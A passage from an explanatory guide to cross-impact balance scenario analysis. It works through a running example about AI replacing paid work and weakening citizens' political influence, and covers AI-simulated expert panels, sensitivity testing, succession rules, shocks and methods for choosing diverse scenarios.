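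They also say they know of no earlier study that used an AI panel for cross-impact balances. Two later papers reuse the same matrix, so all three depend on one set of simulated judgements. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld, 2026) finds five consistent configurations in it: two dominated by fossil fuels, two intermediate and one close to net-zero emissions. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) uses it to study surprises.

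Reusing a matrix can also obscure where its judgements came from. Ross describes the source as an AI-simulated panel, but Ross and colleagues refer to "scores agreed by the experts", although these experts were characters played by Gemini. Any paper that reuses such a matrix should state beside the results that the experts were simulated by AI.

The main statistical worry is that the five experts share one model and therefore many of its mistakes. If n experts make equally large errors, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, their average is only as accurate as that of

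n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. Five experts with unrelated errors count as five. If the correlation is 0.8, they count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2. The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, and human experts who went to the same universities and read the same journals also have correlated errors. But a simulated sociologist and a simulated engineer draw on the same training, however differently they talk.

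Varying the scores at random doesn't remove this problem. In a matrix with 15 drivers, a state's lead over a rival is the difference between two totals of 14 scores each. If all 28 scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of half a point, the errors partly cancel, and the lead's standard deviation is 0.5 × √28, or about 2.6 points. If the model instead gives the net-zero state half a point too much in every row, the errors add up to 7 points. Ross samples each score separately, so his simulations allow for independent errors but are very unlikely to reproduce a shared one.

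Ross and Ross mention that different AI models could play the different experts. That should help insofar as the models have learned different things, but their training texts overlap heavily. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), which covers a related kind of simulation, warns that relying on language models can introduce biases from their training data and narrow the range of possible models to established norms. That would be a serious fault here, because people use this method to find futures they would otherwise miss.

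Using a language model to judge the future of AI is even riskier. Its training texts are likely to include the best-known stories about AI taking over, responses to those stories and a great deal of science fiction. When it scores how AI affects citizens' influence over government, it may simply reproduce the most common plot. Companies also train their models to talk about AI in certain ways, which could make the scores too reassuring or too gloomy. Comparing a model's scores with what happened in past technological changes wouldn't show whether its scores for AI are reliable, because its training texts already describe how those changes turned out.

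A team can easily ask several companies' models the same questions, reverse the order of the states, or describe AI as "a new workforce that costs less than people" and see whether the scores change. It can also have a human panel score a random sample of perhaps 100 influences without seeing the model's answers. Until somebody has run these checks on a matrix about AI, it is safer to use simulated panels to find objections to human scores than to replace those scores.

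### Changing one score at a time

The simplest sensitivity test is to change a single score by one point and run the analysis again. In the running example, only six of the 60 scores can alter the list of futures. These are the scores for the influence of AI work, AI-made culture and sharing on the two states of citizens' hold. They produce the tie in Future B, and changing any one of them by a point in the wrong direction breaks it. The other 54 scores can each change by a point in either direction without adding or removing a future.

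The panel can use this to decide where to spend its time. Debating whether limits deserve a 3 or a 2 for keeping people in work would not change the results, but discussing the political effects of sharing could determine whether one of the three futures remains.

The same tie also depends on what the scores mean. Ross and colleagues point out that the scores only rank influences from weak to strong, although the calculation adds them up as if they were measurements. Future B passes because the calculation treats a strong influence (3) as equal to a moderate one (2) plus a weak one (1), which no expert was asked to judge. If a strong influence were worth 4, Future B would have a consistency value of 2, and if it were worth 2.5, the future would fail. Multiplying every score by the same number would not change which futures pass, since all the leads would grow in proportion.

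### Changing many scores at random

Changing one score at a time misses combinations of small errors. A team can instead vary many scores at random, repeat the test thousands of times and count how often each configuration passes. Ross and Ross define a configuration's robustness as the share of runs in which it passes.

The calculation can be done by hand for the running example. Suppose each non-zero influence on work, citizens' hold and culture is equally likely to be one point stronger, one point weaker or unchanged. The rows still sum to zero, and the influences on policy stay fixed. Three of the varied influences act on citizens' hold in Future B, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely combinations. In 17 of them, the changes cancel out or favour a strong hold, so Future B passes in 63% of runs. Futures A and C pass in every run.

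These percentages describe how well a result withstands errors of a chosen size, not how likely the futures are to happen. The details of the test can change them. For example, if no score may exceed 3, the influence of sharing can become weaker but not stronger, and Future B passes in 15 of the 27 combinations, or 56%. Ross cuts off his sampled scores at −3 and 3, which puts futures that depend on a score at the end of the scale at a similar disadvantage.

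When Ross sampled uncertain scores and added shocks, 2.8% of 500 runs ended with high emissions, an outcome that stayed at or near zero in his other simulations. He presents this as a rare outcome that a single matrix could hide, and doesn't claim that 2.8% is its probability. But the errors he assumed grow sixfold between 2025 and 2050, whereas the simulated panel had agreed to let them grow by half. By 2050, a score with the lowest confidence would have a standard deviation of 9 points, so about three quarters of its sampled values would be −3 or 3. Ross did no full sensitivity analysis, so it is unclear how many of the 14 high-emission runs depend on the assumed growth in errors.

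Ross and colleagues tested how errors in the German matrix would affect the effort needed to push the system from one consistent configuration to another. They added random errors to the matrix 10,000 times and found that their results barely changed. But they held the five configurations fixed, so they didn't test whether all five would still be consistent with slightly different scores.

Ross notes that adding random errors to the scores can't reveal a driver the team left out. If the running example needs a column for other countries, varying the existing 60 scores won't add it.

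### Configurations that narrowly fail

If the scores are uncertain, a configuration that narrowly fails deserves almost as much attention as one that narrowly passes. Weimer-Jehle calls the size of the failure the configuration's "inconsistency", which is its consistency value with the minus sign removed. A team can set an allowance and keep every configuration whose inconsistency does not exceed it.

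In the running example, an allowance of 2 points adds one future that the original list left out. In it, AI does most of the work, citizens share the profits and control the government, and people still make most of the culture. Without the allowance, this future fails only on culture, where AI-made culture scores 1 and human-made culture scores −1. The same future appeared when the dissenting panellist rescored the influence of work on culture, and it passes in 26 of the 81 equally likely combinations (32%) in the random test above.

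An allowance of 3 points adds three more configurations. In one, citizens live on a share of AI profits under a government they can't remove. In the other two, people still do most of the work although the government already shares out AI profits. The allowance should therefore reflect how wrong the scores could plausibly be. Larger matrices need a larger allowance, because each total adds up more scores, and their errors accumulate.

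## Adding time, speed of change and shocks

Nothing in the matrix pushes a country away from a configuration that passes the balance test. Gradual disempowerment takes years, and what people can still do about it depends on how much they have already lost. The test finds configurations in which this process could end, but not how a particular country would get there or which one it will reach.

In the running example, the configuration closest to most rich democracies today passes the pair check but fails the balance test, so the country can't stay where it is. The list of Futures A, B and C doesn't show which of the three it is heading for. To find out, an analyst has to let the drivers change.

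### Four rules of succession

In a succession, the analyst moves drivers that fail the test to better-supported states, recalculates the scores and repeats. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for choosing which drivers move:

- All at once: every failing driver moves to its highest-scoring state. Analysts usually use this rule.
- One step at a time: every failing driver moves towards its highest-scoring state, but only as far as the neighbouring state.
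- Most strained first: only the driver with the largest shortfall moves.
- Fastest first: the analyst ranks the drivers by speed, and only the fastest of the failing drivers moves.

A box has a finite number of configurations, so every succession either stops or starts to repeat itself. It stops at a consistent configuration, where no driver fails. All four rules therefore have the same stopping points, but the same starting configuration can lead to different stopping points under different rules. The starting configurations that lead to the same outcome form that outcome's basin.

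In the opinion network of five people, the failing configuration in which Tom is indifferent and Nancy and Max disagree takes five steps to settle when everyone updates their opinion at once. Tom switches from indifference to agreement and then to disagreement, and the network ends with Nancy and Max agreeing and the other three disagreeing.

### From the present day to Future C

The next table applies the same rule to the running example. If two states tie, the driver stays where it is.

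| Step | Paid work | Citizens' hold | Culture | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | People | Strong | People | Neither |
| 1 | AI | Strong | People | Limits |
| 2 | People | Weak | People | Sharing |
| 3 | AI | Strong | People | Neither |
| 4 | AI | Weak | AI | Sharing |
| 5 | AI | Weak | AI | Neither |

The present-day configuration reaches Future C in five steps. Of the 24 configurations, 20 end in Future C, 2 in Future A and 2 in Future B.

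That is weaker support for the pessimists than it looks, because the steps make little sense as events. Each driver responds to where the others were one step earlier. In step 1, employers replace their staff while voters, who still had jobs when they decided, pass limits to protect those jobs. In step 2, the limits bring the jobs back, but voters have meanwhile reacted to losing them by exchanging the limits for a share of AI profits. Step 1 also combines limits with AI doing most of the work, the only pair the panel had ruled out as impossible.

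If the driver with the largest shortfall changes first, the route is shorter and makes more sense. Work has a shortfall of 4 and policy a shortfall of 3, so work moves to AI. Culture follows, then citizens lose their hold, and the country reaches Future C in three steps, with no change in policy. But the results from other starting points are quite different. If drivers with equal shortfalls move together, the basins now contain 10, 3 and 11 configurations.

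This rule also has a weakness, because it compares shortfalls across drivers. If the panel doubled every score that acts on policy, the same three futures would pass the balance test, but the shortfall for policy would rise to 6. Policy would then move before work, and the present-day start would go straight to Future A. A team that uses this rule needs to be sure that a 3 for policy means the same as a 3 for work, which panels rarely discuss.

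Moving one step at a time requires states with a natural order, as with income, where a country has to pass through a medium level to get from low to high. Policy's states have no such order, so the result depends on the order in which the team lists them. If the team lists them as limits, sharing and "neither", a run starting from the present day ends in Future B, because a government moving from "neither" towards limits has to stop at sharing on the way. With "neither" in the middle, the run ends in Future C, and with limits in the middle, it never settles.

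### Which driver is fastest

At the present-day start, only work and policy fail, so under the fastest-first rule the outcome depends on which of the two is faster. If policy is faster, the government introduces limits before employers replace their staff, and the country reaches Future A in one move.

If work changes faster, jobs go first, which puts pressure on citizens' hold, culture and policy. If policy changes next, followed by culture and then citizens' hold, voters use their remaining power to get a share of the profits, and the country reaches Future B. If culture changes next, followed by citizens' hold and then policy, voters lose that power before they can use it to get a share, and the country ends in Future C.

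The four drivers can be ranked by speed in 24 ways, few enough to sort by hand. From the present-day start, the 12 rankings in which policy is faster than work lead to Future A. The four in which policy is slower than work but faster than citizens' hold lead to Future B, and the eight in which policy is slower than both lead to Future C. The speed of culture does not affect which future this start leads to.

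| Rule | Present-day start ends in | Basins of A, B and C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | C | 2, 2, 20 |
| Most strained first | C | 10, 3, 11 |
| Fastest first: policy, work, citizens' hold, culture | A | 6, 6, 12 |
| Fastest first: work, policy, culture, citizens' hold | B | 4, 8, 12 |
| Fastest first: work, culture, citizens' hold, policy | C | 8, 4, 12 |

The matrix is the same in every row, so two people could agree on all 60 scores and still expect different futures. Part of the dispute about gradual disempowerment is of this kind. Tom Davidson argues that a slow process gives people years to respond, which amounts to claiming that policy changes before citizens lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the response would come in time or survive competition.

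A team therefore has to support its ranking, like its scores, with a mechanism and a historical case. For this box, it would ask how long employers need to replace most of their staff, and how long a legislature needs to notice the job losses and pass a law. Software spreads quickly, but reorganising a hospital or a ministry around it takes years. Laws can take years too. Governments sometimes act within weeks in an emergency, but they may never treat gradual job losses as one.

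A single ranking is also too crude, because it gives a driver the same speed in both directions even though a parliament can quickly repeal protections that took a decade to win. Steps have no set duration, so three steps could take three years or thirty.

### Why basin sizes are not probabilities

A basin of 20 out of 24 does not mean Future C has an 83% chance, because basin size depends on the order in which drivers move. With the same matrix, C's basin is only 46% of the configurations when the most strained driver moves first. The count also treats all 24 starts as equally likely, but a real country has only one. In the third row of the table, Future C has the largest basin, yet the present-day start leads to Future A.

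Basin sizes also depend on how finely the team divides the drivers. Suppose it splits a weak citizens' hold into "weak" and "very weak" and gives both the same scores, which increases the box to 36 configurations. If policy changes fastest, followed by work, citizens' hold and culture, the share of configurations that end with AI doing the work under a government that citizens can't control rises from a half to two thirds, even though the team's judgments haven't changed.

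Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, found a similar dependence on the rule using scores from real experts. Their three drivers for a large region of the world were population, income per person and education. Each could be low, medium or high, which gives 27 configurations. When all drivers moved at once, 15 of these led to low population with high income and education. The poverty trap (high population, low income and low education) was reached only from itself. When the fastest driver moved first, these basins grew to 17 and 6 configurations. Anyone who treated basin size as probability would have judged the trap six times as likely under the second rule.

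Under the all-at-once rule, eight of the remaining starts ended in a cycle in which a high-population region alternated forever between low income with medium education and medium income with low education. The cycle disappeared when only one driver could move at a time, and Schweizer and colleagues conclude that simultaneous movement caused it.

The running example can also produce such a cycle. At step 4 of the route to Future C, the strong and weak states of citizens' hold are tied. If the tie were broken in favour of a strong hold, instead of leaving the hold weak, the country would alternate between two configurations. Voters with a strong hold would obtain the shared income but lose their hold in the same step. In the next step, the government would abolish the income and restore their hold. The cycle breaks as soon as one driver moves before the other, and the country then settles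 in Future B or C.

Some cycles result from the judgements themselves. In the earlier example, the government keeps introducing and repealing its AI regulations under every succession rule, because only one of the two drivers is inconsistent at any step. Running a second rule is an easy way to tell such cycles from those caused by the choice of rule.

### Leaving the order to chance

If nobody knows how fast each driver changes, an analyst can choose the next driver to update at random. Schweizer and colleagues try this by picking one driver at each step, with equal chances for all, and moving it to its best-supported state. The resulting sequence of configurations is a Markov chain, so the chances of the next configuration depend only on the present one.

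The following chances for the running example again assume that ties leave a driver in place. Work and policy are equally likely to move first, so Future A has a chance of one half. If work moves first, policy and citizens' hold are equally likely to be the next of those two to move, so B and C have a quarter each. Ranking the drivers at random once and keeping that ranking seems just as neutral, but it gives B only a sixth and C a third, because a government that was too slow to save the jobs will probably be slow the next time as well. Schweizer and colleagues also settle ties at random. Under that convention, Future B would eventually turn into C, since every tie is another chance for citizens to lose their hold.

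In three other versions, a driver is more likely to make a move the more it would raise the driver's score, but occasionally moves the wrong way. These versions differ only in the formula that turns scores into probabilities. Schweizer and colleagues found that one formula put nearly all the long-run probability on the rich, well-educated configuration, while another spread it over the 27 configurations about as widely as an even choice among 12. The experts' scores were the same for every formula, so the percentages depend heavily on a formula that no expert had endorsed. Schweizer and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as forecasts.

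Random movement is more useful for finding ways out of a resting place. In one of these versions, the poverty trap had two exits, each with a 5% chance per step, and both began with a fall in population growth followed by better education. Another version suggested that escapes last longer if incomes rise at the same time. Schweizer and colleagues compared these routes with a review of population research and found reasonable agreement. This isn't fully independent evidence, since the experts who supplied the scores presumably knew much of that research. For AI, there is no comparable record of countries entering or leaving Future C.

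### Several periods, several matrices

All of these rules use the same matrix throughout, but the influences could change over twenty years. Before AI labour is cheap, for example, a policy of "neither" puts little pressure on employers to replace workers.

Vögele, Poganietz and Mayer adapted cross-impact balances to abrupt changes in *How to deal with non-linear pathways towards energy futures*. They objected that the energy scenarios used to advise governments extend trends in straight lines, although the central variables have often changed abruptly. In their method, some drivers have thresholds. The team finds the consistent configurations for the first period, and if a driver has crossed its threshold in one of them, the team draws up a new matrix for the next period. Repeating this produces a tree in which each path from trunk to branch tip is a possible sequence of configurations.

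The tree preserves the order of events, since each matrix applies to a situation that the previous period produced. It is also laborious to build. Zhao (2023) points out in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* that a team can't know in advance which thresholds the drivers will cross, so it has to keep asking its experts for another matrix.

Zhao proposes collecting all the matrices at the start, one for each period. The team finds the consistent configurations in each matrix, keeps the one with the largest basin and links the selected configurations into a chain. This saves meetings, but each period still needs its own scores. For a box of 15 drivers with three states each, six periods would raise the number of scores from 1,890 to 11,340. Zhao calls the scoring the most onerous part of the procedure and gives no worked application.

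The larger problem is how the method chooses the winner. Zhao describes the chain as the most probable path, but basin sizes can't show that. Nothing connects one link to the next, either. In the running example, Future C has the largest basin under every rule in the table above, so a chain starting from today's arrangement would continue to C even under the rankings that take today's arrangement to A or B.

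Zhao notices one symptom of this. If a matrix treats good and bad states symmetrically, the best and worst futures have equally large basins, and the chain can jump from one to the other between neighbouring periods. Zhao suggests letting experts vote or multiplying basin sizes by hand-picked values, with higher values for better states when the study is about development. But giving good outcomes extra weight will itself produce a path to them. It would be simpler to start each period from the configuration in which the previous one ended and apply succession with the new matrix.

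### Shocks

A war, a financial crash or a court ruling can shift a driver that the matrix would have left unchanged. The easiest way to include such a shock is to change one driver's state by hand and see whether the country returns to its earlier scenario.

Suppose a country has settled in Future A and its highest court strikes down the limits. Work, citizens' hold and culture stay the same, but policy changes to "neither", which puts the country back at the present-day start. It returns to Future A if parliament replaces the law before employers act, and otherwise it ends up in B or C.

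There are five ways to change a single driver in Future A: one each for work, citizens' hold and culture, and two for policy. The country returns to Future A after one to four of these changes, depending on which of the table's five rules applies. It returns to Future C after four or all five single-driver changes. Both futures have a consistency value of 3, so that value is a poor guide to how well a future withstands a shock. On these scores, Future C, the one Kulveit and colleagues fear, is more persistent than Future A under every rule in the table.

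Ross builds shocks into a larger model, using the AI-simulated matrix for Germany's energy transition. All 15 drivers start in their middle state, and the model runs through six periods from 2025 to 2050. Within a period, the most strained driver moves first and at most seven moves can take place, so the system often has no time to settle. Ross compares four kinds of run, with 500 repetitions each:

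- a one-off shock, in which the random disturbance to the scores in 2030 is 4.5 times its usual size
- three alternative matrices for different storylines, each with its own level of disturbance
- matrices sampled from the experts' uncertain scores, with further disturbances
- ordinary random disturbances around a single matrix

In the runs with the one-off shock, 43% of periods ended in a configuration that failed the balance test. The shortfalls over the six periods totalled 16.5 points on average. Ross uses these figures to measure how far a path is from consistency, which a list of consistent configurations can't show. A policy that looks safe at the start and end of a path may still have to operate under ten years of inconsistent conditions in between.

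The effect of the shock itself is harder to determine. Even without it, the limit of seven moves would leave many periods unsettled, since a system that starts with every driver in its middle state may need more than seven changes to settle. Ross acknowledges that the limit prevents full convergence, and chose it because most periods would otherwise end in the same configuration, close to net-zero emissions. The share of runs on course for net zero also rises sharply in 2030 in all four kinds of run, including those without the larger shock, and Ross attributes the rise to their common starting point. Isolating the shock's effect would require a run with the same settings and an ordinary 2030, which Ross doesn't report.

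The comparison between storylines has a similar problem, because the matrix and the level of disturbance change together. Ross says the differences between kinds of run can't be assigned to a single cause. He also describes this kind of model as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and rejects its use as quantitative analysis of how real systems adjust.

### Changes that last

Succession can return a driver to a state it has left, as when citizens lose their hold, regain it and lose it again in the five-step route to Future C. Schweizer and colleagues caution that the procedure makes sense only if such reversals are possible. Their counterexample is a technological breakthrough, which a later step could undo, though that would be absurd.

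Much of the worry about gradual disempowerment is that some losses would be permanent. A government that no longer needs its citizens could change the constitution, and a profession that has trained nobody for twenty years could have no one left to teach it. If citizens' hold can never become strong again once it is weak in the running example, all 12 configurations with a weak hold lead to Future C under every rule. In the order work, culture, citizens' hold, policy, the basin of C grows from 12 to 16 configurations and that of A shrinks from 8 to 4, because limits introduced after citizens have lost their hold no longer restore it.

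Neither Zhao's method nor Ross's runs include a one-way change of this kind. It would be easy to program, since the software only has to block certain moves. Deciding which changes are permanent is harder, because citizens have sometimes regained power from governments that seemed secure. Those governments, however, still needed people to work and to serve in their armies.

Drivers that appear midway are harder to add. For example, courts might allow AI systems to own property in 2035, and from then on it would matter how much they owned. Zhao keeps the same drivers and states in every period, and Ross's study does not cover missing drivers. Zhao's separate matrices would let a team include such a driver from the start and keep its influences at zero until the period when it begins to matter, but only if someone has thought of the driver in advance.

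These methods only partly cover influences that change in strength. Zhao's matrices can differ from period to period, and in the method of Vögele and colleagues, crossing a threshold can bring in a new matrix. In both, the strength jumps at a point the team has chosen, while many real influences weaken gradually. For example, shared AI profits might give citizens a good deal of leverage at first, but less with each year in which nobody strikes or organises. Future B passes only by a tie, so such a decline would make it fail.

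A new matrix for the 2040s would misrepresent this, because the fall depends on how long people have lived on the payment, not on the calendar year. A country that introduced the payment in 2039 would lose the leverage as quickly as one that introduced it in 2029. Ross's software can choose the matrix according to the path so far, so in principle it could count the years since the payment began. In the runs he reports with alternative matrices, each country keeps the same matrix throughout.

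## Choosing a few futures from the many that pass

The running example leaves only three futures, so a team could write up all of them, but most studies have to choose. Of the 16 energy studies that Weimer-Jehle and colleagues compared, one produced 25 storylines and another 1,725, but each described only four in detail. Most of the others had between two and five. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, also aim for three to five, because people find it hard to compare many scenarios that differ in kind.

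There are more than 400 trillion ways to choose four configurations from ten thousand. Nobody can review them all, so an analyst who chooses by eye will probably stop at configurations that resemble a familiar story. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (2016) describes two common faults in scenario sets. Some sets stay close to business as usual, and others mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. A written selection rule still involves judgement, but readers can see the rule and object to it.

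### The most consistent configurations

The simplest rule is to choose the configurations with the highest consistency. In the running example, Futures A and C have a consistency value of 3 and Future B has 0. A team with room for two scenarios would publish A and C, in which people keep everything or lose everything, and its readers would not see that sharing AI profits was an option.

In larger boxes, the top of the ranking tends to fill up with near-duplicates, as Seeve and Vilkkumaa's invented example about a Finnish electricity company shows. A reduced version has 36 configurations, built from three drivers: who the competitors are (four states), how many customers leave each year (three states) and how far digitalisation goes (three states). Each pair of states has a grade from −3 to 3, and a configuration's consistency is the average of its grades. Each configuration can be written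 as three digits, one for the state of each driver in that order. The six most consistent are 111, with an average of 3; 433, with 2.67; and 121, 211, 333 and 432, with 2.33 each.

The six are variations on two futures, 111 and 433. Both 121 and 211 differ from 111 on one driver, as do 333 and 432 from 433. In 111, the company faces its traditional rivals and few customers leave. In 433, firms from other industries enter the market and customers leave quickly.

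Clustering removes such duplicates by grouping similar configurations and keeping one from each group, as researchers did in a survey-based study of AI futures. Here it would probably keep 111 and 433. The team still has to decide how many groups to form and which member represents each. An unusual future can also be dropped if it is grouped with a more ordinary one.

### Counting differences

Another approach is to choose configurations that differ as much as possible. The simplest measure of distance between two configurations is the number of drivers whose states differ. Tietje (2005), in *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios*, developed a distance indicator for choosing among configurations that experts had rated for consistency. Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015), in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory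 futures techniques*, search for the most diverse small set. The agricultural research partnership CGIAR has used their software for scenarios about food security and livelihoods.

In the running example, Futures B and C differ only on citizens' hold and policy, so the smallest difference between any two of A, B and C is 2. The 20 configurations that passed the pair check include a more varied set, which keeps A and B but replaces C with a future in which people do most of the paid work, citizens' hold is weak, AI makes most of the culture and policy is "neither". This future could be called "jobs without control", since people stay employed but lose their influence over government and culture.

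| Number of differing drivers | Future A | Future B | Future C | Jobs without control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future A | – | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Future B | 3 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Future C | 4 | 2 | – | 1 |
| Jobs without control | 3 | 3 | 1 | – |

The smallest difference within a set of three configurations cannot exceed 3. Work, citizens' hold and culture have two states each, so at least two of any three configurations must share a state on each of these drivers. At most two of the three pairs can therefore differ on each one. Policy has three states, so all three pairs can differ on it. The differences add up to at most 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9, or an average of 3 per pair.

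Futures A, B and C also reach this total, since 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The two sets therefore tie under a rule that maximises the average difference, while maximising the smallest difference favours the set with "jobs without control". But A and C differ on all four drivers, which leaves at most 5 differences for the other two pairs, so one of those pairs must differ by 2 or less. Any set that contains Future A and has a smallest difference of 3 must therefore leave out Future C, the one that Kulveit and colleagues fear most.

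The rule also doesn't narrow the choice to one set. Of the 1,140 ways to choose three of the 20 surviving futures, 24 have a smallest difference of 3, so the team needs another reason to choose among them.

Counting differences treats every driver as equally important. Future C and "jobs without control" differ on one driver, so the count makes them near-duplicates and a clustering program would probably merge them. But most adults have lost their wages in one and still earn them in the other. Seeve and Vilkkumaa use a weighted distance for their plots, in which rare states count for more:

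d² = (1/N) × Σ (1/pᵢ + 1/qᵢ)

The sum runs over the drivers on which two configurations differ, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of all candidate configurations that contain the two differing states. Among the 20 survivors, 4 have limits and 8 have "neither". Citizens' hold is strong in 10 and weak in the other 10. A difference between limits and "neither" therefore adds 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 to the sum, while a difference in citizens' hold adds only 2 + 2 = 4. Giving rare states more weight helps a team notice unusual configurations, but a state's rarity in the box doesn't show how much it would matter to the people living under it.

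In *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki treat all the uncertainties as if they followed a joint bell curve and choose scenarios along the directions in which it spreads most, instead of listing configurations. Experts need to supply relatively few numbers, but the approach is awkward for a driver like policy, whose states have no natural order.

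### Covering every state

Seeve and Vilkkumaa object that distance rules can leave out some states altogether. The running example can produce an extreme case. Take four configurations that all have "neither" as their policy:

- people do the work and make the culture, and citizens' hold is strong
- people do the work, AI makes the culture, and the hold is weak
- AI does the work and makes the culture, and the hold is strong
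- AI does the work, people make the culture, and the hold is weak

Any two of these four scenarios differ on exactly two drivers, and no set of four in this box has every pair differing on more than two. A program that used only this rule could return these four to a government that wanted to compare limits with sharing.

Seeve and Vilkkumaa's own rule is to choose the smallest set of configurations that together contain every state of every driver. If several sets qualify, they compare the least consistent configuration in each and choose the set where it is most consistent. For the reduced electricity example, they compare two sets of four configurations, both of which cover all ten states.

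| Set | Consistency of each member | Lowest | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 432, 333, 211, 121 | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 433, 332, 221, 111 | 2.67, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 2.42 |

The rule selects the set in the upper row, which has the higher minimum, although it leaves out 111 and 433, the two most consistent configurations in the box. Both sets are equally varied, with a smallest difference of 2. Seeve and Vilkkumaa's preference makes sense if readers would dismiss a whole report because of one implausible scenario. A team that cared more about including the best-supported futures would choose the other set.

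Including every state in at least one chosen future is a modest requirement, because the set can still miss combinations of states. Futures A, B and C together contain all nine states of the running example, but they leave out the combination in "Jobs without control", where people are employed under a government they can't control.

Clients may also have requirements that a selection rule doesn't cover. In 2017, Seeve and Vilkkumaa's method helped Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which keeps the country supplied during crises, prepare scenarios for 2030. The box had ten drivers with four states each, or 1,048,576 configurations, and software kept the 10,000 most consistent. The rule could have found four that together covered every state. But the client wanted five scenarios, including some states that the most consistent configurations didn't necessarily contain, so the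 team chose by hand from a plot that placed similar configurations close together. The plot's two axes captured only about 31% of the variation and didn't show most of the difference between two of the five chosen scenarios. The team was partly choosing by eye again, although the software also displayed the states of any configuration a user clicked on.

### Futures that matter to a decision

A government choosing a policy needs to know where that policy would fail, and a diverse set of scenarios may not include those failures. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) therefore look for scenarios that expose a policy's weak points and also differ from one another. They designed the method for the large numbers of scenarios that computer simulations produce, but the idea also applies to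 a morphological box.

Suppose a government plans to tax AI profits and share them out. In Future B, the plan works. The most useful future to pair with it is one in which AI does the work and makes the culture, everyone receives the payment, and citizens' hold is weak. The two futures differ on only one driver, so a distance rule would not select both. But the difference matters to this government because it determines whether citizens can defend their income.

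However, the set suits only the decision it was built around. A trade union deciding whether to demand limits would need different scenarios from the same box. Choosing scenarios this way also gives influence to whoever defines the decision, since a ministry that asks only how to pay for the income won't see futures in which the income is a means of control.

### When to write up a rejected future

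"Jobs without control" passes the pair check but fails the balance test. Paid work falls short by 4, as it does in the present-day configuration. Citizens' hold also fails, because a weak hold scores −1 and a strong hold scores 1. Culture is tied, and policy passes. On these scores, employers would soon replace their staff, or citizens who still had jobs would regain their influence.

This scenario is worth publishing because somebody could miss the danger it describes; being different from the other scenarios wouldn't be enough. A ministry that watched only the employment figures would see nothing wrong, even after voters had lost the power to change its policy. A country could also pass through this future on the way to Future C, which is one step away if work changes next. In that case, the scenario should cover a few years and not present the arrangement as permanent.

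To present this configuration as lasting, the writer has to say which scores would have to change, and two changes are enough. First, the absence of limits and sharing would have to stop favouring AI in paid work, perhaps because customers insist on dealing with people. Second, AI-made culture would have to weaken citizens' hold by 2 points instead of 1. The configuration then passes, with ties on work, citizens' hold and culture. But the second change makes Future B fail, because a strong hold there would score −2 − 2 + 3 = −1. A report that presented both as lasting would be using two different views of how culture affects politics, and its readers should know that.

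If a team has room for four scenarios, it can keep A, B and C and add "jobs without control". Carlsen and Talebian found sets of global environmental scenarios fairly diverse, and they point to a possible trade-off between covering more futures and adding redundancy. The fourth scenario lowers the smallest difference between any two scenarios from 2 to 1, but it adds three pairs of states that the others lack: human work with a weak hold, human work with AI-made culture, and human work with a policy of "neither". That is probably worth an extra chapter, provided the team states in the heading that this future failed the test.

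A configuration that contains an impossible pair is a different matter. Nobody should write it up unless the team has first withdrawn the exclusion.

### From configuration to narrative

The cross-impact matrix already contains many of the causes that a narrative needs. The writer can build the main plot from the largest scores between the chosen states and the subplots from the smaller ones. In Future B, the largest score is the 3 from sharing to a strong hold, so the main plot should be about how a secure income lets people stand up to their government. The story should also include lost jobs and AI-made culture, because together they cancel this gain.

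The writer should also name the driver with the smallest lead, because that is where the story could most easily have gone differently. In Future B that driver is citizens' hold, with a lead of 0, so describing a confident, stable democracy would misrepresent the result.

Everything else comes from the writer. The following table shows how a few sentences of Future B could be annotated.

| Sentence in the scenario | Basis |
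| --- | --- |
| By 2045, most of what employers spend on labour goes to AI. | State of the driver |
| People campaign against ministers without fearing for their income. | Score of 3 from sharing to a strong hold |
| Voters remove a government that tries to freeze the payment. | Score of 1 from a strong hold to sharing; the attempted freeze is an addition |
| Parties struggle to find volunteers, as most people spend their evenings with personalised AI dramas. | Score of 1 from AI-made culture to a weak hold; the volunteers and dramas are additions |
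| Parliament introduced the payment in 2034, after a hospital strike. | Addition |

The added details make the scenario readable, but they also make it seem more likely than the configuration alone, just as extra detail made events seem more likely to the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman studied. Marking the additions lets a reader reject the hospital strike without rejecting Future B. A succession can supply the order of events but not their dates.

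Narratives can also take other forms. The Finnish team gave each scenario a three-phase timeline from 2018 to 2030 and a diagram of how its driving forces and main events influenced one another.

### Workshops in five cities

In *Building scenarios for urban mobility in 2030*, Tori, te Boveldt and Keseru combined cross-impact balances with creative workshops in five cities at the same time. Their research group, Mobilise, lists the cities as Tel Aviv, Valencia, Kalisz, Budapest and Padua, and describes the results as "do-nothing" scenarios, meaning futures without a new policy response. The cross-impact analysis produced "raw scenarios", and the workshops provided material for turning these into narratives and images.

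The team built one cross-impact matrix centrally and then adapted it to each city, which Tori and colleagues found can save a lot of time. Five separate matrices, each with 15 three-state drivers, would need 9,450 scores, while a shared one needs 1,890 plus the local corrections. But if people in Padua and Budapest start from the same scores and change only what looks wrong to them, their scenarios may resemble each other because of the template. *H2020 SPROUT scenario building* (Tori, 2023) includes the central matrix, the workshop instructions and the whole process for Kalisz, so other researchers can examine how that city's version developed.

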